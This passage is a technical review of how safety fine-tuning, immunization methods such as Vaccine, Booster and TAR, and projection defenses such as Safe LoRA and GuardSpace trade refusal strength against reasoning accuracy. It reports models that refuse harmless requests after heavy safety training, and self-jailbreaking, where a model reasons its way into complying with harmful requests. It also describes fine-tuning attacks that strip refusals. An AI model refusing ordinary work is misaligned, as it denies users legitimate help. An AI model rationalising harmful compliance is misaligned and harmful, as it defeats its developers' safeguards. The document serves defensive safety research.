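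An experiment on chat models suggests that the learning rate isn't the whole explanation. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, used $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning, because high rates caused severe forgetting, and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for LoRA, because low rates made it learn slowly. Even at a tenth of LoRA's learning rate, full fine-tuning on refusals alone reduced MATH500 accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while LoRA reduced it by less than four.

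### Stable rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions than refusals require. Any weight update $\Delta W$ can be split into simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and adds to one direction in the output. The singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ give the strengths of these pieces. The stable rank is

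$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which roughly counts the pieces that matter. An update with 50 equally strong pieces has a stable rank of 50. One with a single strong piece and 100 others a tenth as strong has a stable rank of only 2, even though its ordinary rank is 101.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, so the largest rank-1 component accounted for only 1% to 2.5% of an update's squared Frobenius norm. Rank-1 LoRA achieved similar safety with a single component per matrix, so most of what full fine-tuning changed was apparently unnecessary for refusing.

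This fits earlier research on chat models, which found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model refuses. But unnecessary changes aren't always harmful. A high stable rank shows that an update is spread over many directions, but we need separate evidence to show that those directions matter for reasoning.

The overlap between the update and the original weights may provide such evidence. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found less overlap with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in most parts of the model, although the difference was sometimes small. Mou and colleagues found a clearer difference in chat models. They compared the eight main input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. In the matrices with the most overlap, the highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular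 and 1 means identical.

A similarity below 0.1 may only mean that LoRA's updates are unrelated to the main directions, not that they tend to avoid them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the highest of 64 such comparisons is usually around 0.04. The high overlap from full fine-tuning is the unusual result.

The size of the update doesn't explain LoRA's advantage either. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers. On harmless prompts, though, it changed the model's internal activations less.

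If overlap were the main cause of the accuracy loss, removing more of it should help. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model with rank-4 LoRA. One method penalized overlap during training. Another deleted the parts of the finished update that lay along the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. The deletion also weakened safety, so they scaled up the rest of the update. This gave slightly better results on AIME, GPQA and MBPP+, but slightly worse results on HumanEval+. They call the gains modest and inconsistent, which suggests that overlap with the strongest directions causes at most a small part of the remaining loss.

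### Rank, projection and layer

Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the LoRA settings to find the smallest update that works. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and accuracy on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. In the earlier version of their paper, ranks 1, 4 and 8 performed about equally well, while rank 64 noticeably reduced both GPQA accuracy and safety.

Changing the rank in these runs also changed the factor that scales the update. LoRA adds the update $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, and $\alpha$ was 16 in every run, so the factor $\frac{\alpha}{r}$ was 16 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 64. The smaller factor may have slowed the learning of refusals at rank 64, which would explain the worse safety. It doesn't explain the lower accuracy, since weaker updates should do less damage.

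Adding LoRA to the attention layers made little difference. Within the MLP layers, the choice of matrix mattered more. An MLP layer in these models computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ computes a large set of features, the gate controls how strongly each one passes through, and the down-projection writes the result back. Training only the up-projection gave a better trade-off than training all three matrices, while training only the gate or only the down-projection gave a worse one.

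Training 16 layers in the middle of the model was often sufficient, and training early or late layers instead gave worse results. Other researchers had already found that the middle layers of chat models represent whether a request is harmful, so a small change there could plausibly have a large effect on refusals.

These comparisons use the same noisy benchmarks as the main experiment, and the differences between good settings are small. The comparisons support using a low rank more strongly than they support any particular choice of matrix.

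### A bound on the loss

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove a result about when LoRA should preserve an existing ability. They replace the language model with linear regression, in which one weight matrix $W$ maps inputs to outputs. The base task represents reasoning and the fine-tuning task represents safety. Each task has a matrix $\Theta$ of ideal weights and a subspace $V$ containing the inputs that matter for it. Outside $V$, the inputs are noise. The average squared error on a task is

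$$L(W) = s^2\,\|P_V(W-\Theta)\|_F^2 + \sigma^2\,\|P_{V^\perp}W\|_F^2,$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are the strengths of the signal and the noise, and $P_V$ and $P_{V^\perp}$ project onto $V$ and onto everything perpendicular to it. The first term is the error on relevant inputs. The second is the error from responding to noise. Let $C = s^2\|\Theta\|_F^2$ be the error of a model whose weights are all zero, scaled to be the same for both tasks.

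Training starts from a model perfect at the base task, so $W = \Theta_{\text{base}}$. Full fine-tuning then minimizes the error on the safety task alone. The weights the model uses for reasoning don't help with that task and respond to its noise, so the optimum removes them completely. This leaves an error of at least $C$ on reasoning.

LoRA can't remove everything, because its update has rank at most $r$. Suppose safety needs rank $r_{\text{ft}}$. The optimal update spends that much of its rank on learning safety and uses any excess to delete the strongest parts of the reasoning weights. The resulting error on reasoning satisfies

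$$L_{\text{base}} \leq C\,\frac{r-r_{\text{ft}}}{d_{\text{base}}} + o(1), \qquad d_{\text{base}} = \frac{\|\Theta_{\text{base}}\|_F^2}{\|\Theta_{\text{base}}\|_2^2},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for terms that vanish as the noise becomes weak. The intrinsic dimension $d_{\text{base}}$ has the same formula as the stable rank, applied to the ideal weights for reasoning instead of to an update. If an ability is spread over many directions, deleting a few does little damage.

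For an excess rank of 4 and an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is $4/118.5$ of $C$, or about 3%. It rises to about 26% of $C$ when the intrinsic dimension is 15.5, and to more than three times $C$ when it is 1.2. The last bound is uninformative, because deleting all of the reasoning weights would only produce an error of about $C$.

If the rank $r$ is too low, LoRA can't fully learn the safety task. The error on that task is at least $C(1-r/d_{\text{ft}})$, where $d_{\text{ft}}$ is the intrinsic dimension of safety. If that dimension were 100, rank-1 LoRA would leave at least 99% of the error. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behavior is simple and the ability being preserved is spread over many directions.

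### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a linear model with one weight matrix, normally distributed inputs and unlimited training data. It also assumes that:

- the base task and the safety task use perpendicular sets of inputs;
- the noise in each task is weak compared with the signal in the other;
- every direction needed for safety is strong enough that learning it reduces the error more than deleting a reasoning direction would;
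- training continues until it reaches the optimum.

The first assumption, that safety and reasoning inputs are perpendicular, is hard to accept for language models. If it held, what the model learns about safety would have almost no effect on its answers to reasoning problems. That would rule out the refusals of harmless tasks that Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw in their own coding tests.

The last assumption matters most for full fine-tuning. In the linear model, gradient descent learns the safety task at a rate proportional to $s^2$ and erases the reasoning weights at a rate proportional to $\sigma^2$. Suppose $s^2$ is 100 times $\sigma^2$ on the safety task. By the time the model has closed 99% of the gap to the ideal safety weights, the reasoning weights have shrunk by only about 4.5%, and the error on reasoning is about 0.2% of $C$. Stopping there would avoid nearly all of the forgetting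 without LoRA. The theorem therefore shows how LoRA can protect an ability through prolonged training, but not that full fine-tuning must destroy it.

Nobody has measured the intrinsic dimension of reasoning in a real model, and it isn't obvious how, because a language model has no single matrix of ideal weights for reasoning. The theorem also bounds squared error, which doesn't translate directly into benchmark accuracy. It may explain the experiments, but its numbers shouldn't be used to predict a safety tax.

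### The disagreement over chat models

If reasoning has a high intrinsic dimension and the abilities of a chat model have a low one, LoRA should protect reasoning models better than chat models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with instruction following as the ability to be preserved. They report that LoRA was no longer effective and take this as support for their theory. If that result held generally, reasoning models would lose less ability than chat models when fine-tuned with LoRA.

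Mou and colleagues found that LoRA works well on chat models. They used it to train four such models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. For comparison, they ran full fine-tuning on the same data, with and without 12,000 general examples. Each cell below gives MATH500 accuracy, HumanEval accuracy and the harmful score on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, all in percent.

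| Chat model | Before | Full, safety data only | Full, with general data | LoRA, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 80.94 / 40.05 | 60.4 / 79.69 / 0.05 | 61.4 / 79.94 / 16.25 | 70.2 / 81.16 / 7.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 / 68.63 / 18.30 | 32.6 / 66.28 / 0.05 | 42.0 / 64.63 / 15.30 | 45.6 / 68.40 / 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0 / 40.24 / 56.70 | 0.4 / 38.96 / 0.00 | 14.4 / 39.85 / 29.35 | 12.6 / 40.21 / 7.15 |
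| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.8 / 81.22 / 29.55 | 59.4 / 71.55 / 0.10 | 65.4 / 81.22 / 14.50 | 71.0 / 80.36 / 6.10 |

LoRA lowered MATH500 accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 12.3 for full fine-tuning on the same data. Its largest loss, 3.8 points on the 14-billion-parameter model, is about 1.4 standard errors. Full fine-tuning restored more safety in every case, so part of its accuracy loss may come from stronger training. But on the Llama model, LoRA brought the harmful score down to 0.45 with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding general data to full fine-tuning left all four models less safe than LoRA did and, on average, less accurate at mathematics.

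LoRA did lower some models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Mistral-7B lost 3.45 points and Qwen2.5-14B lost 2.24, both well beyond sampling error. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone was far worse for some models. It reduced the Llama model's MMLU score from 54.48% to 9.34%, which is below chance. Mou and colleagues read the responses and found that such models often refused harmless requests.

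They also trained LoRA in three successive rounds, each on new types of jailbreak. MATH500 accuracy fell by one point in Qwen2.5-7B and not at all in the Llama model, so repeated safety training with LoRA doesn't necessarily cause a large loss in accuracy.

The two papers differ in model size, safety data and the abilities they measured. The smallest model that Mou and colleagues trained was more than four times the size of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and small models may have less spare capacity for learning refusals. But size may not be enough to explain the failure, because Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on DirectRefusal with LoRA, and it lost only 0.9 points of average accuracy.

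The low intrinsic dimension of instruction following is another possible explanation, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't measure it. This explanation would also require LoRA to have more than the rank needed for safety, because when the two match exactly, the bound on the loss is close to zero for any intrinsic dimension.

The evidence from Mou and colleagues is stronger because it covers four chat models from three families and includes exact scores. It suggests that LoRA can preserve accuracy in chat models too, so there is little reason to think its benefit is specific to reasoning models. Mathematical and coding ability may be spread over many directions in both kinds of model. If so, the theory would fit these results, and only its application to chat models would be wrong.

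The results on rank fit the theory less well. Mou and colleagues found that very low ranks tended to reduce general performance more than higher ranks did, and that rank 16 worked best for the 14-billion-parameter chat model. According to the theorem, lowering the rank can keep the model from learning safety but shouldn't increase the damage to its other abilities.

A direct comparison would require using the same refusals, rank and learning rate to train a chat model and a reasoning model made from it. Mou and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test a chat model of the same size as their reasoning models.

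### Large losses with LoRA

Later experiments show that LoRA alone doesn't guarantee a small safety tax. Li and colleagues used LoRA in their SafeChain runs, and Lee and colleagues used it when swapping safety data between models. The ranks were 16 and 32, and some models still lost more than ten points of accuracy.

These adapters had a much higher rank than 1, but the rank is probably not the main reason for the losses. Lee and colleagues used the same rank for DirectRefusal, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models lost only 1.54 and 4.74 points of average accuracy. This is the closest independent check on Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result, since both groups tested these two models. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss was small, as they found, but the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter model's loss was perhaps larger than a "slight drop".

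The content of the data may matter more. DirectRefusal teaches one short response to harmful requests, which a small change to the weights can produce. SafeChain and the data in the swap experiment contain tens of thousands of full responses with chains of thought, many of them to harmless requests. Learning from those examples changes how the model thinks, so the update probably acts on the same directions the model uses for mathematics. Such data would violate the theorem's assumption that the two tasks are perpendicular. A low rank limits how many directions training can change, but it doesn't prevent training from changing the ones used for reasoning.

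LoRA may still have reduced these losses, but testing that would require a comparison with full fine-tuning on the same data at a suitable learning rate. Sun and colleagues still treat the safety tax as an open problem. Their method starts with supervised training on safety reasoning, then selects moderately difficult examples, and finishes with reinforcement learning using several verifiable rewards.

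All of these experiments add refusals to a finished model, so they don't show that LoRA would protect a chat model's existing refusals while the model learns to reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that restricting weight updates, as Safe LoRA does, is often ineffective during reasoning training, because learning to reason requires longer training and larger weight changes than ordinary instruction tuning.

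## Immunizing the model before fine-tuning

Immunization changes the model before fine-tuning, whereas LoRA restricts the fine-tuning itself. Immunization suits reasoning models because the group that teaches a chat model to reason is often not the group that made it safe. It could lower accuracy by damaging abilities the chat model already has or by making the model slower to learn new ones.

### What the methods optimize

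Huang and colleagues, who later measured the safety tax, developed both Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine is based on the idea that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. It trains the model to keep refusing when those vectors change:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \leq \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \epsilon),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on the safety data, $\epsilon$ is a perturbation of the embeddings and $\rho$ limits its size. At each step, Vaccine finds the perturbation that raises the loss most and then updates the weights with that perturbation in place. For small $\rho$, the worst-case loss is about $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + \rho\,\|\nabla_e \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\|$, where $e$ stands for the embeddings, so Vaccine penalizes refusals that depend delicately on them. T-Vaccine perturbs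 only the layers that matter most for safety, which saves memory.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea behind Vaccine in *Safety Anchor*. They trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its embeddings close to the original ones. Between steps 120 and 480, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59, although the shift in the embeddings stayed nearly constant. Learning a harmless task shifted the embeddings more.

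Booster also uses harmful text. It simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the model for how much that step would teach it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right].$$

Here $h$ is the harmful loss, which is low when the model readily produces harmful answers. The simulated step has length $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

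RepNoise adds a term to the training loss that measures the distance between the model's representations of harmful text and random noise. Reducing that distance removes information that later fine-tuning could use to recover harmful answers.

TAR extends the simulation from one step to a whole fine-tuning attack. In outline, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big],$$

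where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{resist}}$ is low if the attack failed, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ preserves general ability. CTRL changes the data instead of the objective. It has a language model rewrite question-and-answer pairs, then trains on the curated set.

The training objectives of Vaccine and Booster have no term for mathematics, science or code, so they don't penalize changes that protect refusals but weaken those abilities.

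### One Booster step in numbers

Suppose a toy model has two weights, $u = 3$ and $v = 4$, and its harmful loss near this point is $h = 20 - uv$, which starts at 8. The product crudely represents two layers that produce harmful text together. We set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the values *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses for Booster.

1. The gradient of the harmful loss is $(-v, -u) = (-4, -3)$, which has length 5.
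2. The simulated harmful step moves the weights by 0.1 in the opposite direction, to $u = 3.08$ and $v = 4.06$. The harmful loss falls from 8 to 7.495, a drop of 0.505, and the penalty is five times that, or 2.52.
3. At the new point the gradient is $(-4.06, -3.08)$. Booster subtracts this from the first gradient, which gives $(0.06, 0.08)$, and multiplies the result by $\lambda$ to get $(0.3, 0.4)$.
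4. Booster returns to the original weights and makes the real update. With a learning rate of 0.5, and ignoring the safety loss, the weights become $u = 2.85$ and $v = 3.80$.

The harmful loss is now 9.17, and another simulated step would lower it by only 0.480 instead of 0.505. Repeating this many times would make the model learn harmful text more and more slowly.

The drop is close to $\alpha$ times the length of the gradient, or 0.5. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) derive this approximation in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and conclude that penalizing the drop favors regions where the harmful loss is flat. They argue that flatness alone isn't enough, so their method also makes the curvature of the harmful loss very uneven, which slows gradient descent. They report that the method largely preserves the model's ability to learn harmless tasks.

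A flat region can also be the bottom of a valley, where the model has already learned to give harmful answers. The safety loss keeps Booster out of such valleys. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, start from the same idea of flatness and show that Booster's update is the special case where $\lambda$ is constant. Their method sets $\lambda$ to zero whenever the ordinary safety update already flattens the harmful loss enough, which might avoid some unnecessary changes.

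The toy model also shows how accuracy could suffer. Both weights shrank by 5%, so if the model also used their product for arithmetic, that ability would weaken too. The model would also relearn arithmetic more slowly, because the gradient depends on the same two weights.

### Accuracy on the task being learned

Most studies of immunization fine-tune the protected model on one task and test it on that same task. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this with GSM8K in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*. They safety-trained three models with either an ordinary method or an immunization method, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy and then the harmful score, in percent.

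| Safety training | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2 / 19.5 | 56.8 / 26.1 | 60.0 / 11.3 | 52.7 / 19.0 |
| Vaccine | 23.2 / 5.4 | 52.7 / 21.0 | 63.3 / 12.1 | 46.4 / 12.8 |
| Booster | 44.0 / 5.9 | 57.3 / 29.0 | 68.8 / 10.9 | 56.6 / 15.2 |
| RepNoise | 37.0 / 29.9 | 57.2 / 23.8 | 64.4 / 20.0 | 52.9 / 24.6 |

On average, Vaccine lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, RepNoise left it unchanged and Booster raised it by about four. The effects varied widely between models. Vaccine lowered accuracy by 18 points on Llama3-8B but raised it by 3.3 on Qwen2-7B, and most of Booster's gain came from Qwen2-7B. Booster made only the Llama model clearly safer, while RepNoise made two of the three models less safe.

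Vaccine seems to lower accuracy partly by slowing learning. When Ham and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data for Llama3-8B from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, the accuracy gap between Vaccine and ordinary safety training narrowed from 16.7 to 12.3 points. But the added data also weakened the protection. With the share of harmful examples fixed at 10%, the harmful score rose from 5.4 to 40.4 with Vaccine and from 5.9 to 59.3 with Booster. Ordinary safety training scored 63.2 at 2,500 examples, so Booster was providing very little protection at that point.

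On purely harmless GSM8K data, the Llama model scored 41.1% after ordinary safety training and 22.9% after Vaccine. There was little harm for Vaccine to prevent, since the harmful score was already just 2.2 with ordinary safety training, compared with 1.3 with Vaccine.

Lu and colleagues got a less favorable result for Booster. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, again with 10% harmful data, and tested it on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 82.8% without a defense, 76.2% with Booster and 75.1% with Vaccine. Booster's loss of 6.6 points is more than three standard errors. Booster also failed to reduce the harmful score, which was 71.5, compared with 71.1 without a defense. Vaccine lowered it to 64.3.

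Booster may have helped in one study and hurt in the other because the studies started from different models. Ham and colleagues appear to have used pretrained models, which still had much room to improve on these problems. Lu and colleagues describe their starting model as safety-aligned, and its score after fine-tuning suggests that it could already do most of the mathematics. Booster might help a model gain new skills but damage the skills it already has. A chat model about to receive reasoning training is closer to the model Lu and colleagues used.

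Both groups also tested Vaccine and Booster against their own methods, which they may have tuned more carefully. Lu and colleagues do say they used the recommended settings for both defenses.

### Accuracy on broader tests

Immunization appears to lower accuracy much more when the test covers abilities that the fine-tuning doesn't train. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test bed for defenses of this kind and measured accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions before any further fine-tuning.

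T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced the accuracy of the Llama 3 8B models from about 40% to about 8%, roughly what guessing would give. The T-Vaccine model often copied one of the worked examples in the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. Without examples in the prompt, it still scored only 7%, because it refused many questions and got others wrong.

CTRL's rewriting procedure doesn't seem to have caused its collapse. When Hossain and colleagues trained the same model on the same mix of data without the rewriting, it failed in the same way. They suggest that the training settings or the data sources need adjusting. A developer could therefore blame a defense for damage that any training with those settings would have caused.

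For TAR, they tested the model its creators released. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended Llama model. In 22% of its responses, it failed to name an option by letter, although the prompt asked for one. Using a language model to grade the answers by content raised the score to 24%, so most of the loss remained. The TAR paper reported a smaller loss on MMLU, the older and easier test, from 67.3% to 54.7%. These losses occurred even though TAR's objective includes a term to preserve general ability.

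With its default settings, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points. Hossain and colleagues then searched for the settings that best resisted a weak attack, which reduced the loss to 8 points. They weren't selecting for accuracy, so a search that did might find settings with a smaller loss. Neither configuration withstood a full-strength attack.

Changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy give some indication of how scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks would change. Hossain and colleagues found that when fine-tuning attacks lowered a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, its mathematics and coding scores usually fell by at least 10% too. They didn't check whether the same holds for damage from immunization.

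### Why one method can look both cheap and expensive

Booster raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points in one study and lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's by 14 points in another. The studies used different models and settings, and they also measured accuracy at different stages. Hossain and colleagues tested their model straight after immunization, while Ham and colleagues first trained theirs further on the tested task.

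Fine-tuning can restore a great deal of the accuracy lost to earlier safety training. In experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab, ordinary safety training lowered the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B from 28.0% to 17.0%. Fine-tuning on GSM8K then raised it to 63.3%, even though half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Anyone who looked only at the final score would miss the earlier loss. Fine-tuning doesn't restore abilities that its data don't cover.

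Ham and colleagues compared immunization with ordinary safety training, which may already have lowered accuracy. In a separate run, they trained the original Llama3-8B on refusals and GSM8K together, and it reached 47.9% accuracy. When they did the safety training first, it reached only 43.4% with the same 1,000 safety examples and 39.9% with 10,000. The joint run was also much safer, with a harmful score of 2.0, compared with 48.1 and 16.2 for the two sequential runs. A method that matches the accuracy of ordinary safety training can therefore be several points less accurate than mixing refusals into the task data.

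The T-Vaccine paper reports accuracy on the tasks used for fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the method may not have been designed to perform well before fine-tuning. That focus is reasonable for a service that customizes a model for one narrow job, but less so for a reasoning model, because people who train a model on mathematics usually also want it to answer science questions and write code.

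### The nearest tests to a reasoning model

Entesari and Fazlyab tested immunization on two Qwen-3.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave each model safety training, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on GSM8K problems mixed with an equal number of harmful examples. The accuracy test used 200 GSM8K problems, and the scores after fine-tuning are averages of three runs. Each cell gives accuracy, then the harmful score, in percent.

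| Training | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 43.4 | 18.5 / 55.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 17.0 / 35.0 | 25.0 / 54.6 | 17.5 / 78.6 |
| Ordinary safety training, then fine-tuning | 63.3 / 63.7 | 30.0 / 68.1 | 35.5 / 89.4 |
| Vaccine, then fine-tuning | 37.8 / 69.7 | 22.7 / 68.7 | 14.0 / 84.3 |
| Booster, then fine-tuning | 42.7 / 71.5 | 59.7 / 61.9 | 34.2 / 90.8 |

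Compared with ordinary safety training followed by fine-tuning, Booster lowered accuracy by 20.6 points on the smaller Qwen model and raised it by 29.7 on the larger one. Vaccine lowered it on all three models, by 7 to 26 points. On the smaller Qwen model, both methods also raised the harmful score. Even when only 5% of the data was harmful, that model's accuracy was 49.8% with Vaccine and 46.0% with Booster, compared with 66.5% with ordinary safety training.

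These numbers are weak evidence about reasoning. Entesari and Fazlyab don't mention a thinking mode in their setup, and they limited each answer to 256 tokens, which is too short for a long chain of thought. They also capped the training text at 512 tokens.

The limit on answer length may have distorted even the ordinary GSM8K scores. Before any training, the three models solved between 18.5% and 38.0% of the problems, while the older Qwen2.5-7B chat model solved 77.7% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The three models probably scored lower because many of their answers hit the limit before reaching a result. If so, much of their gain from fine-tuning came from learning to write short solutions. Booster's large loss on one Qwen model and large gain on the other could then reflect how readily each model learned to do this.

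Vaccine and Booster also trained for longer, running for 20 epochs as in their original recipes, while ordinary safety training ran for three. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the extra epochs rather than the immunization objective.

Hossain and colleagues applied these defenses to models including Qwen3-8B, which can write long chains of thought. But they describe the collapse on MMLU-Pro only for the Llama models, and the fine-tuning that followed the defenses was meant to remove refusals, not to teach reasoning. Li and colleagues tested circuit breakers on finished reasoning models, which is realignment.

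None of these studies measured the accuracy of a chat model that was immunized and then trained on long chains of thought, so they don't directly show how much accuracy a reasoning model loses to immunization. The fair comparison is still between two models with identical reasoning training, one immunized and the other given equally long ordinary safety training, so that any accuracy lost to extra epochs isn't blamed on immunization.

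### Why the cost might be higher for reasoning models

There are reasons to expect a higher cost, but they are hypotheses, and one could argue the opposite for some of them.

Reasoning training is often longer than the fine-tuning in these experiments, and longer training weakens immunization. Lu and colleagues found that the harmful score rose above 30 within ten epochs under existing defenses, including Vaccine and Booster. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues also warn that protection fixed before fine-tuning may not withstand many steps or a high learning rate. A developer who wanted refusals to survive could immunize more strongly, for example with a larger $\rho$ in Vaccine or $\lambda$ in Booster, but this would probably lower accuracy more. Longer training also gives a model that learns slowly time to catch up, as the Vaccine model began to do with more GSM8K data.

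Learning to reason may also require larger changes to the weights. Booster flattens the harmful loss only near the starting weights, so its protection isn't guaranteed after a large change. If mathematics and harmful text depend on some of the same weights, as in the toy model, immunization would also slow the learning of mathematics. This slowdown could matter a great deal when the model has to change substantially within a fixed training budget, though it might hardly matter when a small adjustment is enough.

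Small errors could also add up over a long chain of thought. Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $q$, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, the model solves a fraction $q^n$ of the problems. Suppose immunization raises the error rate per step from 0.1% to 0.2%. Accuracy on 10-step problems falls from 99.0% to 98.0%, a drop that could easily go unnoticed on GSM8K. On 500-step problems, it falls from 60.6% to 36.8%.

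Real reasoning models can catch their own mistakes, which would reduce this effect. If a model corrects 90% of its errors, the same change lowers accuracy on 500-step problems from 95.1% to only 90.5%. But if immunization also lowered the correction rate from 90% to 80%, accuracy would fall to 81.9%. Measuring accuracy separately for short and long solutions would show whether losses grow with length.

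Immunization also might not protect refusals during reasoning training. Booster and TAR prepare a model for training on harmful text, which reasoning data usually don't contain. Yong and Bach describe self-jailbreaking, in which a model uses its reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests after harmless training. An immunized model could still learn to do this even if it remained slow to learn from harmful examples, and the developer would then lose accuracy without keeping the refusals.

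## Projecting updates onto or away from a safety subspace

Unlike immunization, projection restricts the training update itself. Developers can use nearly the same linear algebra for two purposes. When teaching a chat model to reason, they can restrict the reasoning update to protect refusals, though the model may learn less. They can also restrict the safety update when realigning a finished reasoning model, which is meant to preserve its reasoning but may leave it unsafe.

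### Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, protects refusals. It acts after an ordinary LoRA run has finished and treats each layer separately:

1. Subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$. In practice these are a chat model and the pretrained model it came from.
2. Build the matrix $C = VV^\top / \|V\|_F$, which emphasizes the directions that alignment changed most.
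3. Multiply the LoRA update $\Delta W$ by $C$, and compute the cosine similarity $\rho$ between $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$.
4. If $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

$C$ scales each direction by how strongly alignment changed it, so it isn't strictly a projection. An exact projection onto the directions in $V$ would often do nothing, because the difference between two full weight matrices usually covers every direction. "Safety subspace" is also a loose name, because $V$ contains everything the model learned in instruction tuning, including some mathematics.

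*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares Safe LoRA with its own method on four chat models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Its method uses the same similarity test as Safe LoRA but blends each failing layer with the matching layer of a second LoRA model trained on refusals. Each cell below gives GSM8K accuracy, then the harmful score on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, both in percent.

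| Chat model | Before | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.67 / 5.0 | 27.37 / 27.8 | 26.15 / 10.2 | 26.96 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.80 / 11.3 | 78.24 / 28.3 | 77.90 / 15.1 | 78.50 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 58.38 / 18.2 | 70.13 / 25.3 | 74.37 / 22.3 | 72.90 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.60 / 14.2 | 77.00 / 22.1 | 78.10 / 19.4 | 78.40 / 10.1 |

Safe LoRA had almost no effect on these models' accuracy. The largest drop, 1.22 points on Llama-2, is within sampling error, and both Qwen models scored higher with the defense. It reversed about three quarters of the safety loss on the Llama models but less than half on the Qwen models, where it presumably changed the updates less.

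These models also had little to learn. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen2.5-7B chat model solved 77.71% of GSM8K problems before any fine-tuning, so most of its 22-point gain here probably came from learning the expected answer format. A small weight change can teach a format, and a defense can trim that change without much loss of accuracy.

### GuardSpace

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which restricts the update during training instead of afterwards. To define the protected directions, GuardSpace runs harmful prompts through the chat model and records the inputs $X$ to each weight matrix $W$, so it needs no unaligned model.

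First, it uses a singular value decomposition of $WXX^\top$ to split $W$ into components ranked by how much they contribute on those prompts. It then freezes the strong components and uses the weakest ones as the starting values of the LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$. Ordinary LoRA starts from an update of zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that starting from the weakest components instead also makes the new task easier to learn.

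Second, it builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto the null space of the harmful prompts, meaning the directions that their activations don't use. The layer computes

$$(W' + BAP)\,x,$$

where $W'$ holds the frozen weights. Since $PX = 0$, the adapter contributes nothing on the recorded harmful inputs, however much $A$ and $B$ change.

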